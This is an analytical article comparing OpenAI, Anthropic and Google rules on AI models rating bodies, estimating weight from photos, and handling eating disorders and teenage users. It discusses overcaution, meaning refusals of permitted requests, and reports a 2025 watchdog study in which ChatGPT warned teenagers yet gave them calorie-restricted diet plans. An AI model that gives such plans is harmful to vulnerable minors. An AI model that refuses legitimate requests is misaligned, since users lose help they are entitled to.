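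OpenAI tells models to be explicit about any instruction they can't fulfil and then carry out the rest. If an adult asks in one message for a score, a weight and a body-fat percentage, and the model is willing to give only the weight, it should say that it is leaving out the other two.

Safe completion affects how a model declines requests but doesn't determine which ones it should decline. If no rule forbids estimating an adult's weight from their own photo, the model should give the estimate with suitable caveats. A partial answer would then be more polite than a refusal but just as overcautious.

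### Five requests

The October text settles parts of the following five cases and leaves the rest to inference.

#### An adult's own photo

Suppose an adult uploads a photo, writes "this is me" and asks for a score out of ten and a weight estimate. The privacy rule shouldn't prevent an answer. It covers private information about "people", which literally includes the user, but it makes no sense to protect someone's weight from themselves. If nothing in the conversation suggests distress, no other root rule seems to apply. The model should offer the score as an opinion, with reasons, give the weight as a rounded range and ask for the user's height.

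This result is inferred from OpenAI's rules on opinions, ranges and needless refusals. The professor's roast is similar to scoring a body, but OpenAI does not apply any of these rules to a photo of a body.

One passage, however, could be read as a reason to doubt users who say a photo is of them. In it, a 41-year-old father asks a model to change his mind about a political candidate. OpenAI lets the model give him general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone could write "this is me" under an ex-partner's photo just as easily. But OpenAI drew this conclusion about political manipulation, where it says it is deliberately cautious, and an impostor could do much less with a rough weight than with a tailored campaign message. Elsewhere, the Model Spec tells models to assume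 good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

#### A stranger's photo

If a user photographs a woman on a train and asks how much she weighs, the user can't waive the privacy rule on her behalf, because the rule has root authority. OpenAI doesn't specify whether her weight counts as private or sensitive. Its examples concern information a model might look up, such as a mayor's personal phone number or employees' home addresses, and none involves inferring something from a picture.

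The main argument for answering is that every passenger can see roughly how large the woman in the photo is. OpenAI also lets models process private information that users supply, such as by turning an uploaded alumni directory into a table of names and phone numbers. But this exception covers only information in the user's input, and the photo does not state the woman's weight. By estimating it, the model would add a personal detail that she never disclosed.

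The model should probably decline to estimate the person's weight, but describe what is visible if the user has a reason to ask. This inference is weaker than the one for the user's own photo. A professional boxer would be an easier case, because the model could report the weight announced before a fight without judging the photo.

The Model Spec does not clearly prohibit mocking the woman's size when a user requests it. OpenAI's list of protected groups does not name weight, though it ends in "etc." The rule against abuse is a user-level default, so explicit instructions can override it unless they violate another principle. Read literally, the published text protects her from insults less firmly than it protects her phone number. OpenAI probably did not intend this.

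#### An unasked remark during a recipe chat

A user points a phone camera at the kitchen and asks what to cook with the vegetables on the counter. The model can also see the user and suggests a salad because they look as if they could lose some weight. This breaks the guideline just as choosing dishes to match the user's traditional dress would. The Model Spec states the rule, but its application to weight is an inference.

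The remark can't be justified as a health warning, because a large waist is far from an emergency. OpenAI wants a model to interrupt a video call when it sees something that could cause imminent injury or death, such as unstable scaffolding above the user. Even when a user walks away from a lit stove, the model should say nothing until dark smoke appears.

The rule is only a guideline, so context can change the result. If the user said earlier that they were trying to lose weight, the model can suggest lighter dishes and explain why, since the suggestion would be based on the user's statement rather than the photo.

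#### A fitness app that demands numbers

The developer of a fitness app built on OpenAI's models might instruct the model to return weight and body-fat percentage as single numbers, without caveats, for every photo. OpenAI ranks developer instructions above user instructions and guidelines, so this instruction would override the preference for ranges and hedged wording. OpenAI states this ranking, but applying it to body estimates is an inference.

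A programming example suggests how the model should handle the missing height. A developer asks for code in another language and wants only valid code in return. OpenAI marks a clarifying question as a violation but approves of a code comment that states an assumption. Similarly, the model should return its numbers without asking questions, and note the height it assumed if the app's format has room.

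The developer's instruction does not remove the root rules on privacy and self-harm, though the privacy rule may be hard to apply because the model often can't tell who uploaded a photo or whose body it shows. An instruction to output numbers also doesn't clearly permit a diagnosis. To permit one, the developer would have to explicitly override the rule on medical advice.

The app's users have less say than users of plain ChatGPT. In another of OpenAI's examples, a student tells a tutoring bot to ignore its instructions and solve an algebra problem, but the bot keeps giving hints, as the developer wanted. Someone who asks the app to stop showing their weight is in a similar position. OpenAI asks models to consider what developers would plausibly want, and a sensible developer might be happy to let users hide their weight, but a strict output format leaves the model little room to leave it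 out.

#### A user who mentions an eating disorder

A user who says they are recovering from anorexia might send a photo and ask for their body-fat percentage. OpenAI says the model should acknowledge the feelings of someone in this position without judging them, avoid diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance, and never change the subject or end the conversation. In OpenAI's example, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without others noticing. In the approved reply, the model expresses sympathy, says that starvation is not a healthy solution and offers to look for alternatives.

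That user asked for help with something plainly dangerous, whereas a body-fat percentage is harmless to most people. Withholding the number here is an inference from the Model Spec. The case for it is that a person with anorexia may treat any number as a target to get below. An estimate from a photo could also be several points off, so the user might restrict their eating because of an error. A safe completion would leave out the figure, say so, and offer to talk about what prompted the question or to help the user prepare for an appointment with their care team.

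This protection is less secure than it looks because the rule on mental health discussions is a user-level default. The user could write "skip the sympathy and give me the number" and set much of it aside. The user can't override the root rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, which also applies when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to someone's safety. OpenAI does not state whether a body-fat estimate could count as enabling self-harm, but it plausibly would if the user had just described skipping meals. The evidence of risk is much weaker if the user mentions an eating disorder from fifteen years ago and wants an estimate for marathon training. Refusing because of that one remark would probably be too cautious by OpenAI's own standard.

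## OpenAI's rules for users under 18

OpenAI has listed appearance ratings among the things ChatGPT should avoid with teenagers, but it has published no rule against scoring an adult's body on request. A 15-year-old who sends ChatGPT a photo and asks for a score out of ten should therefore get a different answer than an adult would. The list appears in a policy paper for lawmakers, while the rules that bind users, models and outside developers are in other documents.

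### What people may not do to minors

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate usage rules with one policy for all its products. The policy banned "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors" and "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors". The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 keeps both phrases word for word. *We're updating our Usage Policies* mentions clearer protections for children and teenagers, but the new wording is mostly about sexual exploitation, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

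OpenAI applies the policy to both users and outside developers. The ban on shaming applies whoever owns the account, so an adult breaks it by uploading a photo of a neighbour's daughter and asking for jokes about her size. The Model Spec gives a grown woman photographed on a train much weaker protection from the same jokes.

The policy fits less well when teenagers ask about their own bodies. A 14-year-old who asks for a starvation diet is both the person breaking the rule and the person it protects. OpenAI presumably had other people in mind, such as a coach who uses ChatGPT to write crash diets for a junior swimming team. When teenagers ask for themselves, the rules for the model matter more than the policy.

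A rating breaks the policy only if it shames or stigmatises. "Seven out of ten, and you have good posture" probably doesn't, but "three out of ten" might. A developer whose app scores teenagers' looks couldn't rely on this distinction for long, because any honest scoring system gives some people low scores.

Organisations that serve minors through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, must also follow the *Under 18 API Guidance*. It requires them to take "reasonable steps" to keep what minors see safe and suited to their age. OpenAI suggests content filters, monitoring, advice to minors on using AI responsibly and, where the law or the product calls for it, age checks. These are suggestions, so a school sports app could filter weight-loss advice, skip the age checks and still argue that it had complied.

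### The Teen Safety Blueprint

OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint on 6 November 2025. In *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025), it called the document a roadmap for building AI tools responsibly and a starting point for policymakers. According to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025), the company hoped lawmakers would use it to write safety standards. At the time, several US states were considering AI safety laws, a group of senators was introducing a bill to ban chatbots for minors, and OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT.

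According to the Cyberbullying Research Center's summary of the rules, ChatGPT should avoid reinforcing harmful body ideals with teenagers, so it should not, for example, rate appearance, compare bodies or coach extreme dieting.

This goes further than the usage policy because it treats any rating as the problem, whatever the score. That seems right for teenagers. A girl who gets nine out of ten still learns that her body is something to score, and she may come back for another score after gaining weight.

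OpenAI's objection to comparing bodies plainly covers a boy who uploads his own photo next to a footballer's and asks how they compare. Whether it also covers two photos of the same boy taken three months apart is less clear. OpenAI probably meant comparisons with other people, but a teenager who checks himself against last month's photo every week could become just as preoccupied with his body.

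The Blueprint would bind companies only if a state copied its wording into law. Until then, a chatbot that rates a teenager breaks no rule by departing from it. It is still a public promise, because the Center lists these limits as part of the experience OpenAI provides to users it classifies as teenagers. OpenAI has since written a similar document for Europe, *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, which it also offers as a basis for discussion.

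### The Under-18 Principles

Six weeks later, OpenAI added rules for the model itself, the Under-18 Principles, to its Model Spec. They apply to users aged 13 to 17, in addition to the general rules. OpenAI had shown a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association.

OpenAI built the principles on four commitments, and each has a fairly direct application to a teenager's photo:

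- Putting teen safety first, even at the expense of other goals, gives the model a reason to withhold a score that the teenager wants.
- Encouraging offline support means suggesting a parent, a doctor or another trusted adult if the question seems to come from distress.
- Treating teens like teens, without condescension, counts against answering a casual question with a lecture on self-esteem.
- Being transparent means telling the teenager that the model is leaving out the score, and why.

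OpenAI's announcement names body image as a higher-risk subject but does not mention ratings. OpenAI also said its principles had guided its existing teen protections in a way consistent with the Blueprint. Together, the two documents give a model good reason to refuse to score a 15-year-old's body, though one is a statement of intent and the other is a proposal to lawmakers.

Fox News reports that when a safety risk appears, the chatbot should put protecting the teenager ahead of the teenager's autonomy, and it should not help them hide risky behaviour from caregivers. These limits also apply to requests framed as fictional, historical or educational, so a teenager shouldn't be able to get a rating by asking for a story in which a talent scout scores the girl in the photo.

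If the model puts protection before autonomy, it should also be less likely to comply when a teenager writes "skip the sympathy and give me the number" than when an adult does.

Fox News also mentions an example in which the chatbot refuses a request about an extreme change in appearance. The example supports refusing body ratings only by analogy, because the user is asking for a plan rather than a judgment of their body. A plan for losing ten kilos in a month can do direct physical harm, while the harm from a score is less direct and varies more between teenagers.

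In August 2026, OpenAI revised the principles and launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users it believes are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the revision goes beyond romantic roleplay. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules are about relationships, but they also restrict compliments. Telling a teenager "I find you really attractive" would now break the rules, even if the only aim was to cheer the teenager up.

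*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for two models released that month, describes how OpenAI applies the principles. OpenAI's safety policies vary by age and set stricter limits for teenagers than for adults on subjects such as eating disorders. The company also trains the models on additional safety data about teenagers and adds protections outside the models, such as limits on the sensitive content teenagers can see.

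### Policies for other developers' filters

A company that builds a chatbot for teenagers can use a ready-made OpenAI policy to check what the chatbot tells users about their bodies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI announced six written safety policies, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". The others cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, dangerous activities, roleplay and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised OpenAI on the policies.

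OpenAI wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run to sort text into categories. Developers write a rule in ordinary language and supply it each time they use the model, an approach that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "bring-your-own-policy". A conventional safety filter instead learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule usually means collecting new examples and retraining the filter.

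The instructions in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* come down to four steps:

1. The developer picks a policy, which is a text containing a set of labels and examples of what belongs under each.
2. The developer's software sends gpt-oss-safeguard this text together with the content to check, such as a teenager's message and the chatbot's draft reply.
3. The model works through the content with the policy as its guide and returns a label.
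4. The software acts on the label, for instance by blocking the reply, passing it to a human reviewer or logging it.

Suppose a developer writes a simplified classifier policy with two labels. "Violation" covers text that scores a minor's looks or urges a minor to lose weight fast, and "allowed" covers general nutrition facts and support for someone who dislikes their body. If a 14-year-old asks for a score and the chatbot drafts "six, or an eight if you lost some weight", the classifier should label the draft a violation. It should label "I don't score bodies, but I'm happy to talk about what's bothering you" as allowed.

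If the draft reads "you look about 55 kg", neither label clearly fits, and the policy doesn't determine which one the classifier should apply. The developer can fix this by adding a sentence about weight estimates. OpenAI supplies test cases with each policy and tells developers to run them before releasing any change. Running them is useful because a new sentence can have side effects, such as blocking a pupil's biology homework on calculating BMI.

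The tool can't process photos. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes the models as text-only. They can catch "rate my body out of ten", but if a teenager sends a swimsuit photo with the word "thoughts?" and gets the reply "not bad", the text doesn't show that anyone is judging a body. The developer would need a second system to inspect the image, or another model to describe it in words first.

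Developers don't have to use these policies. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI lets developers decide how, if at all, to use the model's conclusions. It calls the teen policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. It also warns that they don't reflect all of its internal policies, so they are poor evidence of how ChatGPT treats a teenager's photo.

### Whether a plain weight estimate counts

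A neutral estimate of a teenager's weight, with no comment on whether it is too high, is harder to place than a rating.

| Document | Who has to follow it | A rating of a teenager's looks | A neutral weight estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Users and outside developers | Forbidden if it shames or stigmatises | Probably allowed |
| Teen Safety Blueprint | No one | An example of what to avoid | Not among the examples |
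| Under-18 Principles | OpenAI's models | Probably withheld | Calls for extra care, result unclear |
| Teen policies for gpt-oss-safeguard | Developers who choose them | Fits the category on body ideals | Depends on the developer's wording |

The best argument for allowing an estimate is that teenagers have ordinary reasons to want one. A 16-year-old might be hiring a kayak with a weight limit. People also don't consider it shaming when school nurses weigh children. Refusing could suggest that weight is a shameful subject, the attitude OpenAI wants to avoid reinforcing.

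Weight estimates from photos are likely to be less accurate for teenagers than for adults. A teenager may give the model a height from before their last growth spurt. Someone 1.60 m tall with a BMI of 20 weighs 51.2 kg. If they say they are 1.55 m tall, the model will calculate 48.1 kg from the same BMI, about 3 kg too low.

A teenager's BMI is also easier to misread than an adult's. Adults can compare their BMI with fixed cut-offs, but doctors compare a teenager's with those of others of the same age and sex. A BMI of 24 is in the healthy range for an adult, but US growth charts put a 13-year-old with that BMI in the overweight range. A model that applied the adult cut-offs would wrongly tell that child their BMI was in the healthy range. If it used the growth chart instead, it would be comparing the child with other children, which starts to resemble the body comparisons OpenAI wants to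 avoid.

The principles seem to favour suggesting a scale to a teenager rather than estimating their weight from a photo. If the teenager needs their weight for a kayak, the model can reply in one sentence that a photo is a poor guide and a bathroom scale will give a better answer. That avoids treating a practical question as a sign of illness. The case for withholding a body-fat percentage is stronger because a teenager has fewer ordinary uses for it.

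### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

These rules apply only if OpenAI identifies the user as a teenager. It places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, the system uses evidence such as the topics people choose, when they are active and information about their accounts. A user who signs up with a false birth year can therefore still be placed under the teen rules.

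In December 2025, OpenAI promised to apply the teen rules even when it was unsure whether a user was under 18. Its announcements of July and August 2026 mention only users the system estimates are under 18. OpenAI may have shortened the description without changing the policy.

The reason for defaulting to the teen rules is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *q* be the probability that a user is under 18, *H* the harm of treating a teenager as an adult, and *K* the cost of treating an adult as a teenager. Applying the teen rules does less expected harm when

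$$qH > (1-q)K, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{K}{H+K}.$$

OpenAI has not quantified the harm of treating a teenager as an adult or an adult as a teenager. If the first mistake were nine times as bad as the second, the teen rules would be the better choice for anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18. Most people near that threshold would be adults.

This policy would inconvenience many adults. When teenagers are a small share of users, even a low error rate among adults puts many of them under the teen rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers and that the system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would put 90 of the 100 teenagers and 90 of the 900 adults under the teen rules, so half of the people under those rules would be adults.

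An adult mistakenly given the under-18 protections is usually only slightly inconvenienced and can easily undo the mistake. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) explains that users who think they were misclassified can verify their age and ask ChatGPT to remove the protections. A 30-year-old who wanted a rough weight estimate loses some time and has to prove their age to a company that might not otherwise have asked, which some people will object to on principle.

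Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults have no similar reason to correct it. If a 14-year-old gets the score they asked for, nothing seems wrong and nobody complains. OpenAI will therefore hear much more about adults mistaken for teenagers than about the reverse, and complaints alone would push it to loosen the system.

If a parent asks for an estimate of their 12-year-old's weight, the adult rules would apply even if age prediction were perfect, because the user is an adult. The usage policy still bans shaming the child, but it probably allows the estimate.

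OpenAI described the system as a feature of ChatGPT's consumer plans. The developer of an outside fitness app can't assume that OpenAI has sorted the app's users by age, so the developer has to decide whether to check their ages.

Two features of ChatGPT for Teens could affect teenagers who ask about their bodies. The first is a reminder not to upload private or sensitive images, which OpenAI illustrates with a photo of handwritten maths notes. The reminder would not change what ChatGPT says about a teenager's body after they upload a picture. OpenAI is also adding alerts related to eating disorders for parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. It plans to limit what it shares and to focus on moments when offline support matters most, so a single request for a rating probably wouldn't trigger an alert.

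### Promises and measurements

Critics have mostly accepted the aims of these rules but asked for proof that they work. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but wanted more transparency and outside testing. Torney works for Common Sense Media, which had advised OpenAI on the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. It had also tested ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025 and rated it "High Risk" overall.

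They asked how well OpenAI's age prediction detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, how long parental alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one. Parents who rely on alerts that arrive late or never may watch their child less closely than they would without them.

Global News describes 2025 research in which a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans, including some for calorie-restricted diets. The research shows that a model can include the right warning and still give a teenager the harmful part. It predates the Under-18 Principles, so it isn't evidence that they failed.

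OpenAI had begun to publish measurements shortly before Torney and Radesky wrote. The August system card for GPT-5.6 contains the company's first tests written specifically for users under 18, and one subject they cover is behaviour related to eating disorders. OpenAI built the tests from some of its most difficult real conversations, including attempts to trick the model. It called the results strong and reported gains on sexual content and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. But it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 comparison models, so the results are weak evidence of progress.

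These tests are a real improvement on having none, but they leave most questions about photos open. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and warns that the scores don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Its description of the tests doesn't mention ratings or estimates from pictures. A model could do well by refusing to help a teenager hide an eating disorder and still give a score out of ten to any 15-year-old who asks for one.

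Another result in the card shows why tests before release can't fully resolve the critics' concerns. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Outsiders can't check either result without the underlying data.

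OpenAI's tests of model behaviour also don't measure whether its age prediction works. Suppose the system recognises 90% of teenagers, and the model follows the teen rules in 95% of conversations with those it recognises. A teenager would then get the intended treatment about 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95). If the system recognised only 60%, the figure would fall to 57%, but the model's score would stay the same. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra again included a test on eating disorders, which measures how the model behaves. An answer to Torney and Radesky's question about false ages would supply the share of teenagers the system recognises.

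## What Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publish

Anthropic forbids people to use its Claude models to rank or critique bodies by size or shape. OpenAI publishes no such rule for adults. Google has nothing similar in its guidelines for the Gemini chatbot or in its policy for people who use its generative AI.

The exact wording of a rule matters because it can allow rating a body but not estimating weight, or the reverse. It can also treat a user's own photo differently from a stranger's. This comparison covers only Anthropic and Google. Their rules are not evidence of what Meta or xAI allows, since those companies write their own.

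### Anthropic's ban on ranking bodies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including app users, companies that build on the models, and those companies' customers. A revised version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). In its rules on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct, Anthropic bans content that promotes "harmful idealization of body weight, shape, or type". This includes "shaming, ranking, or critiquing people's bodies based on their size or shape" and treating weight or shape as a measure of someone's worth or discipline.

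How much the rule forbids depends on how one reads "including". On a strict reading, every ranking or critique of a body by its size promotes a harmful ideal, so an adult who asks Claude to score their own physique out of ten has broken the policy. On a looser reading, a ranking counts only if it promotes such an ideal, so a reply like "seven, with good shoulders" might be allowed. The strict reading fits the grammar better, but the looser one gives more sensible results for a bodybuilder who asks which muscles are lagging before a competition, because that critique of his shape probably does him no harm.

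Anthropic had a similar rule two years earlier. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, banned promoting "unhealthy or unattainable body image or beauty standards" and gave as its example using the model to "critique anyone's body shape or size". "Anyone's" plainly included the user. The word "people's" in the new version probably does too, though a user could argue that it means other people.

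The newer text adds shaming, ranking and weight but drops beauty standards, which may matter for faces. Someone who asked Claude to score his jawline in 2024 was arguably asking it to apply an unattainable beauty standard, but a jawline has little to do with the size or shape of a body. If the looks-scoring bot that Vice described ran on Claude, its face scores might now fall outside the rule on bodies, though its remark about "genetically superior guys" would still break Anthropic's separate ban on shaming and humiliating people. Anthropic also revised the policy in September 2025, in its *Usage Policy Update*, so some of the new wording may be older than the November version.

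A plain weight estimate such as "about 70 to 80 kg" is outside the ban on either reading, because it doesn't shame, rank or critique anybody. But small additions can change that. If an app built on Claude tells a user that he is leaner than 70% of men his age, it has ranked his body, even though it started from an ordinary body-fat estimate. To avoid breaking the rule, a developer could show the estimate without the comparison.

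### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

A rule for users doesn't determine how the model answers. Anthropic enforces its usage policy by monitoring accounts, and it may warn users, slow their access or cut it off. It also has safeguards that block some outputs in real time, but says that triggering one doesn't by itself mean the user broke the policy. An adult could therefore ask for a body rating, receive one, and unknowingly violate the policy.

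Anthropic gives Claude instructions in two main documents. The constitution describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model and is the final authority on them. The system prompt for Anthropic's apps is more practical, and its version of 1 September 2026 appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

The passages on refusals and user wellbeing in that prompt do not mention body ratings or weight estimates. The nearest instruction is that Claude should not encourage harsh self-criticism or unhealthy habits around food and exercise. Anthropic adds that Claude should not create content that reinforces self-destructive behaviour, even when asked. Claude therefore has a good reason not to give a harsh rating if a user writes "I know I'm disgusting, just tell me how bad it is out of ten".

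Other Anthropic instructions favour answering. Unless Claude suspects that it is talking with a minor, it should treat the person as a capable adult. It should not make negative assumptions about their judgement, and it should be willing to push back and be honest. These instructions apply to an adult who calmly asks for a blunt opinion of their physique. But in ambiguous cases, Anthropic also wants Claude to try to make sure the person is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way". Claude has to decide whether a photo sent with only the words "rate me" is ambiguous.

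For a weight estimate, Anthropic's guidance on tone is more useful than its guidance on wellbeing. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief and to try to address an unclear question before asking for clarification. A reply that follows this would give a range, briefly note that the photo does not show the person's height, and then ask for it. Anthropic also asks Claude not to use bullet points when it declines part of a request, because it thinks the extra care of writing in prose makes the refusal easier to take.

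#### Signs of disordered eating

Anthropic is much more specific about users who show signs of disordered eating. Claude should not give them precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation, which means "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans". If someone mentions that they have been skipping meals and asks for a protein target hours later in the same chat, Claude should still leave out the figure. Anthropic applies this even to numbers meant to set healthier goals or to show how dangerous the behaviour is, because such details could "trigger or encourage disordered tendencies".

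The instruction is fairly new. Simon Willison reported on his weblog that the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt, dated April 2026, was the first to mention disordered eating by name.

The instruction's wording does not cover an estimate from a photo. "You look to be around 18% body fat" contains a number, but it is not guidance about what to eat or how to train. A model that follows only the wording might therefore refuse to say how much protein to eat but still estimate the user's body fat. Anthropic's reason for the rule applies much better to such an estimate, since someone who treats a calorie figure as a target can do the same with a body-fat percentage. A model that follows that reason would withhold the estimate.

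Anthropic tells Claude not to name a mental health diagnosis that the person has not disclosed, and not to offer causes for someone's restricting or purging that they have not suggested themselves. For example, if a user sends a tenth photo of an ordinary-looking nose, Claude should not bring up body dysmorphic disorder. It can describe what it has noticed, express concern, and suggest a doctor or therapist.

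#### Apps built on Claude

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) states that updates to the published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the API. Another company's fitness app that uses the API gets the model's training but not these prompts, so its developer has to write any instructions on disordered eating. The usage policy still binds the developer, but one who has never thought about eating disorders may ship an app with no instructions about them.

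In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the website's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt, both in single requests and in longer conversations. The comparison covers harmful requests in general, so the effect on questions about bodies could be larger or smaller. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed replies than was desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. When a user has an eating disorder, the system prompt is mainly meant to prevent extra detail.

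### Google's shorter list

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list what Gemini should avoid producing. Google first published such guidelines in July 2024 (Axios, *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*, 2024). As of 30 August 2026, the list had six headings, covering child safety, dangerous activities, violence, harmful inaccuracies, harassment and sexual material. It did not mention body image, attractiveness or weight. The closest entry banned instructions for self-harm, in which Google includes eating disorders.

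That entry would stop Gemini from explaining how to purge but not from scoring a photo, because a score is not an instruction. The heading also covers outputs that "encourage or enable" dangerous activities. Applying that to a low score, which might push a vulnerable person towards starving themselves, would stretch the rule, because Google illustrates it with weapon guides and illegal drugs.

In its rule on inaccuracies, Google says Gemini should not produce false statements that could cause "significant, real-world harm to someone's health, safety, or finances". A weight estimate that is 15 kg too high could cause such harm to someone working out a drug dose, though not to a curious user. Google also rules out medical information that conflicts with evidence-based practice, so judging a teenager's BMI by the adult cut-offs should count as a violation.

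When the guidelines don't cover a request, Google generally wants Gemini to do what the user asks. In *Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google describes the guidelines as deliberately narrow and calls serving the user Gemini's top priority. It says that users may create things other people find offensive, and that "Gemini is what you make it". Google also wants Gemini to leave fewer requests unanswered, and to explain why when it can't respond. Under this approach, Gemini should probably give a score to an adult who asks for one.

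The same Google document gives the example of a user who asks whether North Dakota or South Dakota is the better state. Gemini should point out that people differ, offer a range of relevant information and perhaps ask a follow-up question. A body rating has no clear right answer either, so by analogy Gemini would say that standards of attractiveness vary and describe how the photo might strike people with different standards, without choosing a number. But Google also lets users tell Gemini which perspective to take, so "score me as a bodybuilding judge would" gives it a direction to follow.

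Google does not discuss unprompted remarks about bodies, but it does say that when users upload their own content and ask Gemini to extract information, Gemini should do so "without inserting new information or value judgments". Google's example is an article about climate change. If the principle also applies to photos, Gemini should not comment on a user's waist when they send a gym selfie and ask what brand of shoes they are wearing.

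### Whose body, and what a model may infer from it

Both companies regulate certain uses of personal data, mostly on the basis of consent, but neither has a general rule against its model drawing conclusions about a person in a photo. Their documents contain no direct counterpart to OpenAI's earlier concern about ungrounded inferences.

Anthropic bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality, but the list does not include health or weight. A separate clause forbids collecting or soliciting private information, such as health or biometric data, without permission. Someone who photographs a colleague and asks Claude what she weighs may be soliciting health data about her. However, the clause seems to be about access to records, and Claude would only be guessing a number from her appearance.

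The case is stronger if the user does it every week, because Anthropic also forbids tracking a person by monitoring their biometrics or movements without their consent, whether in real time or from data collected earlier. A manager who charted an employee's waistline from office photos would be hard to defend under that clause. Anthropic exempts analysis that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps where a user has opted in. The exemption covers a man who uploads his own progress photos to an app he chose.

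This distinction between a user's own photo and someone else's applies only to tracking and private data. The ban on critiquing bodies makes no exception for consent, so the same sentence covers a request for an honest critique of the user's own stomach and one for a critique of a neighbour's, even though only the second request has a victim.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, forbids the "insulting of others". A user can therefore ask for a brutal verdict on their own looks without breaking this rule, but not for jokes about a stranger on a train. Google also bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent".

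The phrase "legally-required" means that Google's policy requires consent only where local law does. Where the law requires consent to analyse a picture of someone's body, estimating a stranger's weight without it also breaks the policy. An ordinary snapshot may not count as biometric data, however, since the term often refers to measurements that identify someone, such as a faceprint, and a weight estimate doesn't identify anyone.

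Anthropic and Google both have rules against mocking strangers. Anthropic bans shaming, bullying and body critiques, and Google tells Gemini not to produce malicious attacks or bullying against individuals. These rules protect an adult woman from jokes about her size more clearly than the public text of OpenAI's Model Spec does. The protection doesn't come from either company's rules on discrimination. Google limits those to legally protected characteristics. Anthropic's 2024 list of protected attributes ended with "any other identifying trait", which might have included weight, but Anthropic has since dropped the phrase.

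Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid claims about any individual's mental state and not to diagnose anyone with a mental health condition. This applies to photos as much as to text. If a worried father uploads a photo of his very thin adult daughter and asks whether she is anorexic, Claude can discuss warning signs and how to raise the subject with her, but it should not answer the question from the photo.

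### Users under 18

Anthropic has no counterpart to ChatGPT for Teens because it restricts its own consumer services to people aged 18 and over. *Child safety guidance for developers* states this requirement, and *Protecting well-being of users* also refers to it. A 15-year-old who asks Claude to rate a photo on one of these services is breaking that requirement, so Anthropic has less reason to describe in detail how Claude should treat them.

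In the system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to keep the conversation "friendly, age-appropriate, and free of anything unsuitable for young people" if it suspects the user is a minor. The prompt doesn't list appearance ratings as unsuitable, though OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint does. Most people would probably agree that scoring a child's body is unsuitable, but "age-appropriate" doesn't settle the harder case of whether Claude should estimate the weight of a 16-year-old who wants to hire a kayak.

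Other companies can offer Claude to minors through the API if they follow extra guidelines. Anthropic argues that developers are "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment" because they control the product and know who uses it. That is reasonable for a school sports app whose developer knows that every user is 14, but less convincing for a general fitness app whose developer doesn't know how old its users are.

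Anthropic's rule on bodies protects everyone, so it matters less whether the company gets a user's age right. OpenAI's usage policy bans body shaming only when the target is a minor, so applying it requires knowing or guessing the age of the person in the photo. A classmate's cruel ranking of five girls from a school photo violates Anthropic's policy whether the girls are 17 or 18.

Google's Gemini guidelines mention children only to forbid their sexual exploitation and abuse, and its policy for users does much the same. Neither sets a different standard for a teenager who asks about their own body, though the general rules on self-harm and bullying apply to users of any age. Google could set such a standard in other documents or in the product itself.

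### Fitness and wellness

Neither company rules out fitness apps, but Anthropic gives more detail about the conditions. It sets extra requirements for anyone who uses Claude for what it calls high-risk recommendations, which include diagnosing a condition and recommending a treatment. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it.

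Wellness content, such as education on sleep, nutrition or exercise, is exempt.

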